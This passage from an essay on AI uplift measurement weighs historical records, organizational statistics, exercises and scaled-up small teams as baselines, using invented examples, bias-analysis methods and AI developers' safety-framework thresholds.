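| 0.25 | 9 | 39.6 | 2.8 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 36 | 36.5 | 1.6 | 2.74 |

The bottom row has the smallest standard error, but the standard error measures only chance variation. If unassisted teams today produce 50 assessments, full pooling overstates the uplift by 37%.

### How disagreement lowers the weight

In this example the two averages differ by 15, nearly three times the standard error of the difference (5.3). That is strong evidence that something changed between the old teams and the new ones, so α should be small. The simplest rule, test-then-pool, discards the old data if the difference is statistically significant and otherwise pools them with the new data. A version of the power prior instead estimates α from the data, giving the old records more weight the more closely they agree with the new results.

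Pocock's own method treats the difference between old and new controls as a random quantity with an average of zero and a spread that the researcher sets in advance, as *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2022) explains. If differences of about 5 assessments are typical, the 36 old teams get a weight of 0.1 each and together count as 3.6 new ones. If differences of about 15 are typical, the old teams together count as less than half a new one, and the baseline is 48.5.

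Under this model, there is also a limit to how much information a large archive can add. If past and present typically differ by 5 and the standard deviation among teams is 10, any number of old teams provides at most as much information as (10 ÷ 5)², or four, new ones. A million more old records would reduce the chance error in the old average but not the difference between past and present, so hiring a fifth unassisted team would add more information.

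Disagreement is hard to detect with small concurrent groups, however. If the old average had been 42, the gap of 8 would be only 1.5 standard errors, and a conventional test would miss it. Test-then-pool would give a baseline of 42.8 and an uplift of 2.34, compared with 2.00 from the new teams alone. The four new teams may also have been unusually good, in which case the old records deserve more weight than the disagreement suggests. Hatswell and colleagues report that none of the methods that adjust the weight is guaranteed to keep the false positive rate at the intended 5%.

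Harton and colleagues refine the power prior by weighting each earlier patient separately, according to how closely that person resembles those in the trial. This would suit the ISBSG repository of software projects, where a researcher could give more weight to projects of similar size in the same programming language, but it would not help when the baseline is a single headquarters.

### Where the analogy with patients fails

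Researchers in medicine and labor economics can have enough data to discard most of it. One of LaLonde's surveys supplied nearly 16,000 men. Keeping only one for each of 185 trainees would discard 99% of them but, by the usual formula, increase the standard error by less than half. A researcher with records of only one air operations center has no data to spare. That researcher also can't estimate how much similar organizations differ, and therefore can't tell whether a gap between two of them is unusual.

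Statisticians often justify combining studies by assuming exchangeability, which means treating the old and new studies as random draws from one population of studies. This assumption is plausible for trials of a standard drug in similar hospitals, but it is hard to imagine a population from which the 2003 air center and a present-day corps headquarters would both be random draws.

Patients are also easy to count, even when medical researchers disagree about which ones belong in a control group. The size of an organization depends on who is considered a member, and none of the methods above corrects a mistake about that.

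The two fields also don't provide a standard correction factor, because the direction of the bias varied. Historical controls in medicine usually made new therapies look too good. In LaLonde's study, the comparison groups tended to make the program look too bad for men and too good for women. Dividing every historically based uplift estimate by the same figure would therefore make many of them less accurate.

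A large effect can make these problems less important, but only if it is much larger than the possible error. Peto and Pike, in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, accept that historical controls may be enough if a treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. By the same reasoning, a hundredfold uplift would still be large after an error of 50% or even a factor of five. In the 2003 comparison, however, the choice of whom to count changes the headcount ratio by a factor of almost 80, so a claimed ratio of 98 is too small for this argument to apply.

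The analogy works better for individual cases inside an organization. An insurer handles thousands of fairly similar claims, and researchers could match old claims to new ones much as they match patients. But the same managers and habits affect all of those claims, so even 10,000 of them are evidence about only one insurer.

Small concurrent teams could also help update the record of a large organization. In the example above, today's unassisted teams produce 50 ÷ 35, or about 1.43, times as much as the old ones. If a headquarters of 2,000 people produced 1,400 assessments a week in the same earlier period, scaling by the same ratio would give a present-day baseline of 2,000 assessments a week. This assumes that newer technology helped the headquarters as much as it helped the small teams. It may have helped the headquarters more, since large staffs spend more time passing information around.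 In that case, the corrected baseline would still be too low.

Researchers could measure such errors directly by repeating for AI the comparison that Sacks and colleagues made in medicine. They would choose several dozen tasks with good historical records, estimate the uplift from the records, then estimate it again with a concurrent group. Even with small teams, this would show how often the two methods agree and on which kinds of task they differ. METR's trouble in recruiting developers to work without AI suggests that the concurrent comparisons will become harder to run each year.

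## One AI-assisted team measured against each kind of baseline

None of the cases so far had a known large-organization baseline, so we can't use them to tell which substitute comes closest to it. We can test the substitutes on an invented example, where we set the true baseline ourselves.

Suppose ten people with AI decide 500 disaster-relief cases a day, and an agency of 1,000 people without AI would decide 1,000. Each person with AI decides 50 cases and each person without it decides one, so the true uplift per person is 50-fold. A researcher can observe the ten people but not the agency, and has to use a substitute for the agency.

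| Substitute | Invented data | Cases per unassisted person | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older record | 1,000 people handled 700 cases | 0.70 | 71 |
| Organizational statistics | 1,600 posts, 1,000 cases | 0.63 | 80 |
| Exercise | A pace equal to 1,200 cases for 1,000 people | 1.20 | 42 |
| Ten-person teams, exponent 0.76 | 12 cases, scaled up to 397 | 0.40 | 126 |
| Ten-person teams, exponent 4/3 | 12 cases, scaled up to 5,570 | 5.57 | 9 |

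The people in the older record had slower software. The statistics come from a comparable agency, where 600 of the 1,600 employees do other work. The exercise lasted one afternoon, and its participants were highly motivated. In the last two rows, the researcher multiplies the headcount by 100 and therefore the output by 100^b, which is 33 when b is 0.76 and 464 when b is 4/3. Both exponents come from the dispute over open-source productivity.

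The first three estimates are wrong by 17% to 60%. The estimates from scaled-up teams are two and a half times too high or more than five times too low, even though the researcher measured the teams' output perfectly. An exponent of about 0.96 would have given the right answer, but the researcher could not have found it by measuring ten-person teams, no matter how many.

Uplift per person also differs from the headcount ratio, because the agency produces twice as much as the ten-person team. With the true exponent of 0.96, about 486 unassisted people would match the team's 500 cases, a headcount ratio of 49. A researcher who scaled up the small teams would estimate 164 people with an exponent of 4/3 and 1,353 with an exponent of 0.76.

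### Which way each baseline errs

| Baseline | Main biases | Usual effect on estimated uplift | What can reverse it | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older record | Older tools and procedures | Too high | An exceptionally good staff, or easier cases | Compare a present-day team without AI with the record |
| Organizational statistics | Employees with other duties, vacant posts | Too high | Unpaid overtime, or employees who already use AI | Ask a random sample of employees what they are working on |
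| Exercise | High motivation, no waiting for approvals | Too low, if the measure is speed | Unfamiliar problems and no specialists to call, as in the Air Force sprints | Time the same people on similar cases in an ordinary week |
| Small teams, scaled up | Wrong exponent | Too high if the assumed exponent is below the true one | An assumed exponent above the true one | Predict the output of a much larger team, then run one |

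Some of these checks take little effort. The researcher could phone 200 randomly chosen employees of the comparable agency at random times. If 125 were working on relief cases, the share would be 62.5%, give or take about 7 percentage points. The estimated number of people on the task would then be between 890 and 1,110, and the uplift would be between 45 and 55 instead of 80.

Checking the exponent takes more work, but it corrects the largest error in the example. For a team of 100, an exponent of 0.76 predicts 69 cases a day and an exponent of 4/3 predicts 259. The team would actually handle about 110. When scaled up from that result, the baselines for the two exponents give uplifts of 79 and 21, a much narrower range than 126 to 9.

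### Why errors compound or cancel

Uplift is a ratio, so errors in the baseline multiply. If the older record covered 1,600 posts, including 600 for other work, the researcher would use a baseline of 700 cases divided by 1,600 people and estimate an uplift of 114. The old software inflates the estimate by a factor of 1.43 and the extra posts inflate it by 1.6, for a combined factor of 2.29.

Errors can also cancel out. If the older record left out 300 temporary workers, the researcher would divide 700 cases by 700 people and get the right uplift, 50. A colleague who added only the missing workers would wrongly raise the estimate to 71.

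Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, show that correcting only some of a study's faults can give a badly wrong answer. They simulated 1,000 studies in which breastfeeding reduced children's risk of asthma by 49%. The data had several faults, including misreported asthma and an unrecorded but relevant illness. An analysis that ignored all the faults found an average reduction of about 27%. Correcting only the misreported asthma made breastfeeding seem to greatly increase the risk, while each of the four other single corrections gave a reduction of 24% to 29%. Correcting everything together gave about 50%. Joint correction made little difference in the real study on which they based the simulation, so it doesn't always change the answer.

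This kind of correction is called quantitative bias analysis. It requires an estimate of each bias's size, which the study's own data can't supply. According to *Quantitative bias analysis in practice*, researchers can take these estimates from validation studies, published literature or expert opinion. *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error* describes a version for several biases at once. Researchers list the likely biases, choose a range of plausible sizes for each, then draw thousands of random combinations of those sizes and recalculate the result for each combination.

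The uplift estimate of 114 would fall to about 50, with a range of 36 to 70, if experts thought newer software would make unassisted staff between 1.1 and 1.85 times as productive and old timesheets suggested that 50% to 78% of the posts were for relief work. This assumes that both are 95% ranges and that their errors are unrelated.

The errors may be related, however. An agency that had already specialized would have had few posts for other work and perhaps less to gain from new software. Both would raise the corrected estimate. If the two errors always moved together like this, the range would widen to between 31 and 81. The result is no more reliable than the experts' guesses, but to calculate it the researcher has to write them down, where others can dispute them.

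### What to report

The researcher in the example should report a range for each kind of baseline: 42 to 80 from the three direct comparisons, and 9 to 126 from the scaled-up teams, with the exponents stated. Averaging all five estimates would give 66, but that number would depend mostly on which flawed baselines the researcher happened to include.

Readers also need to know how large an error would overturn the conclusion. The claim that AI makes each person at least ten times as productive would be false only if the agency could handle more than 5,000 cases a day, over seven times the 700 in the older record. Slow software is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A claim of at least 60 times is much more fragile, because it fails if the agency could handle more than 833 cases a day, only 19% above the record. For the scaled-up teams, even the tenfold claim fails if the exponent is above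 1.31.

Small baseline errors can matter in real decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold that the company can meet if AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant contributions from AI. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that the speedup was less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. If Anthropic had overestimated the rate of progress without AI by just 1.5%, the true factor would have been 2. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future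 models.

The same threshold shows why researchers should define output before measuring it. When Anthropic clarified the policy's wording, it acknowledged that an earlier version could mean either that AI doubled the rate of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity. Doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In the current policy's example, if progress in a normal year is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale, a year at double the rate would bring two normal years' progress, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

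For the relief agency, the definition of quality could cut the uplift by more than half. Suppose the AI-assisted team gets 10% of its cases wrong and the agency gets 2% wrong. Counting only correct decisions lowers the true uplift from 50 to 46. If each wrong decision cancels the value of five correct ones, because a family loses its home or a court has to intervene, the uplift falls to 23. The second definition may well be better, but a researcher who chose it after seeing the error rates could have picked it for the result it gives.

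Headcount needs the same treatment. The rule for whom to count should be the same for the team and the agency, unlike in the Maven comparison. If eight engineers must be present to keep the AI system running, the team has 18 members and the uplift falls to 28. Adding 100 technicians whom the agency left out of its own count would then raise it to 31.

Medical researchers rarely follow this advice, although they have had it for years. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials*, reviewed 180 trials that compared treated patients with an outside group. Only 16% had planned in their protocol to use the outside group, and only 18% (32 trials) tested whether the main result held under other assumptions. Eight of those 32 got inconsistent results, and only two of the eight discussed why. Just two of the 180 ran a quantitative bias analysis.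 Studies of AI-assisted teams will probably do no better unless funders or journals require them to follow the advice.

Publishing a plan in advance may be unwise if the task is dangerous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register of such plans, where independent experts could review the methods before data collection begins. They also want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm.

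### Several baselines and one shared task

A study can use several flawed baselines together if their flaws are different. Epidemiologists call this triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith's *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (2017) calls for at least two approaches to the same question, with unrelated sources of bias. Researchers should state the expected direction of each bias where they can, and ideally some biases should point in opposite directions.

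In the example, the older record should make the uplift too high and the exercise should make it too low. If the researcher is right about both directions, the true value lies between 42 and 71, and there is no need to estimate how large either bias is. But a record from an unusually talented staff could make both estimates too low.

A shared task would let the researcher test such assumptions. The older agency might have kept the files of 200 closed cases, with its original decisions and a log of the time each one took. The researcher would give the same files to four groups:

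- the ten people with AI;
- four unassisted teams of ten;
- one unassisted team of 100;
- some of the staff who took part in the exercise.

All the groups would have the same instructions, time limit and ordinary software. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends similar conditions, including the same response format, for comparing people with AI systems. Graders would then score every decision, including the agency's original ones, without knowing who had made it.

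The results would show how to convert one baseline into another. If the exercise staff decided 60 of the files during the exercise but only 50 similar ones on an ordinary day, the exercise exaggerated their speed by 20%, and the estimate of 1,200 cases would fall to 1,000. Comparing the four small teams with the older record would show how much faster unassisted people have become since then, and a power prior could combine the old and new data. The team of 100 would test the exponent.

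Vaccaro and colleagues would add a run with no people. If the AI system alone decided 490 cases as well as the ten-person team did, the team's members would be contributing very little. That might be the most important result for a study of who could do without whose cooperation.

Employing the 140 people on the unassisted teams for an eight-hour day would cost about $87,000, at the professional rate used in the $18.7 million estimate for a full organization. A week would cost about $440,000. These figures exclude recruitment and grading, and don't account for the risk that some participants secretly use AI.

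If the converted estimates agree, the result is more believable, though *Triangulation in biomedical research* warns that methods can agree because they share a bias. Here, all the estimates would rely on the same graders and files. Closed cases with complete paperwork may be easier for AI than cases that require someone to call a bank or visit a damaged house. If so, leaving out the harder cases would make AI look better than it is against every baseline, and comparing the baselines with one another would not expose the problem. The researcher should therefore include some incomplete files and have actors or former officials answer the team's calls.

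### When a fixed threshold is enough

A safety team may object that it needs no large-organization baseline. If the danger is that ten people could decide 500 cases a day, the team can give ten people the AI system and count the cases they decide, without needing an archive, an agency or an exponent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses thresholds similarly. Under it, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers most often define acceptable risk through such capability thresholds, though these measure what a system can do, not how likely or severe the harm would be.

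Fixed thresholds also don't shift when competitors release riskier models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Increases that look small may add up. If every new model could add 20% to the risk of the one before, ten releases would multiply the risk by more than six. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope for models that anyone can download.

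This is a good argument against comparing each model with the previous one, but it doesn't apply to a baseline of people without AI, which stays the same when a competitor releases a new model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use, and recommends that they state clearly which one it is.

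The objection is more convincing when unassisted people can't do the task at all, which makes uplift a number divided by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has given someone a new ability. A pass-or-fail test would also show this, provided someone had checked that people without AI fail it.

Many thresholds in company policies already depend on such a comparison. In Amazon's framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, the test is whether a model provides "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a framework with this wording for not defining how much uplift is material. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, so the baseline is what a large human organization can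 do. Another covers weapons work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of leading specialists, and the policy suggests a world with only the AI models of 2023 as the comparison. This threshold therefore depends on whether a group still needs the cooperation of particular people.

A fixed threshold alone isn't enough to answer that question. Suppose the safety team had set its threshold at ten cases a day. Ten people with AI would pass easily, but ten people without AI would also pass, since they handle 12. The task would never have required more than ten people, so AI would not have removed any need for cooperation. At 500 cases a day, the unassisted team fails by a wide margin, and the comparison shows that AI made the difference.

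Those ten unassisted people are a cheap control group, but they can't show how many others the AI-assisted team has made unnecessary. Forethought's argument about political power depends on that number, though a rough estimate may be enough in a particular case. A leader with ten loyal staff and the AI system could get the cases decided without most of the matching agency's members, whether it has 164 or 1,353. However, an existing institution's large payroll isn't evidence that the task needs so many people, as the 2003 air center showed.

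A company deciding whether to release a model can therefore often use a fixed threshold, as long as it has tested a small group without AI. Someone who claims that the model lets a leader do without 1,000 officials also has to estimate how many officials the work required.
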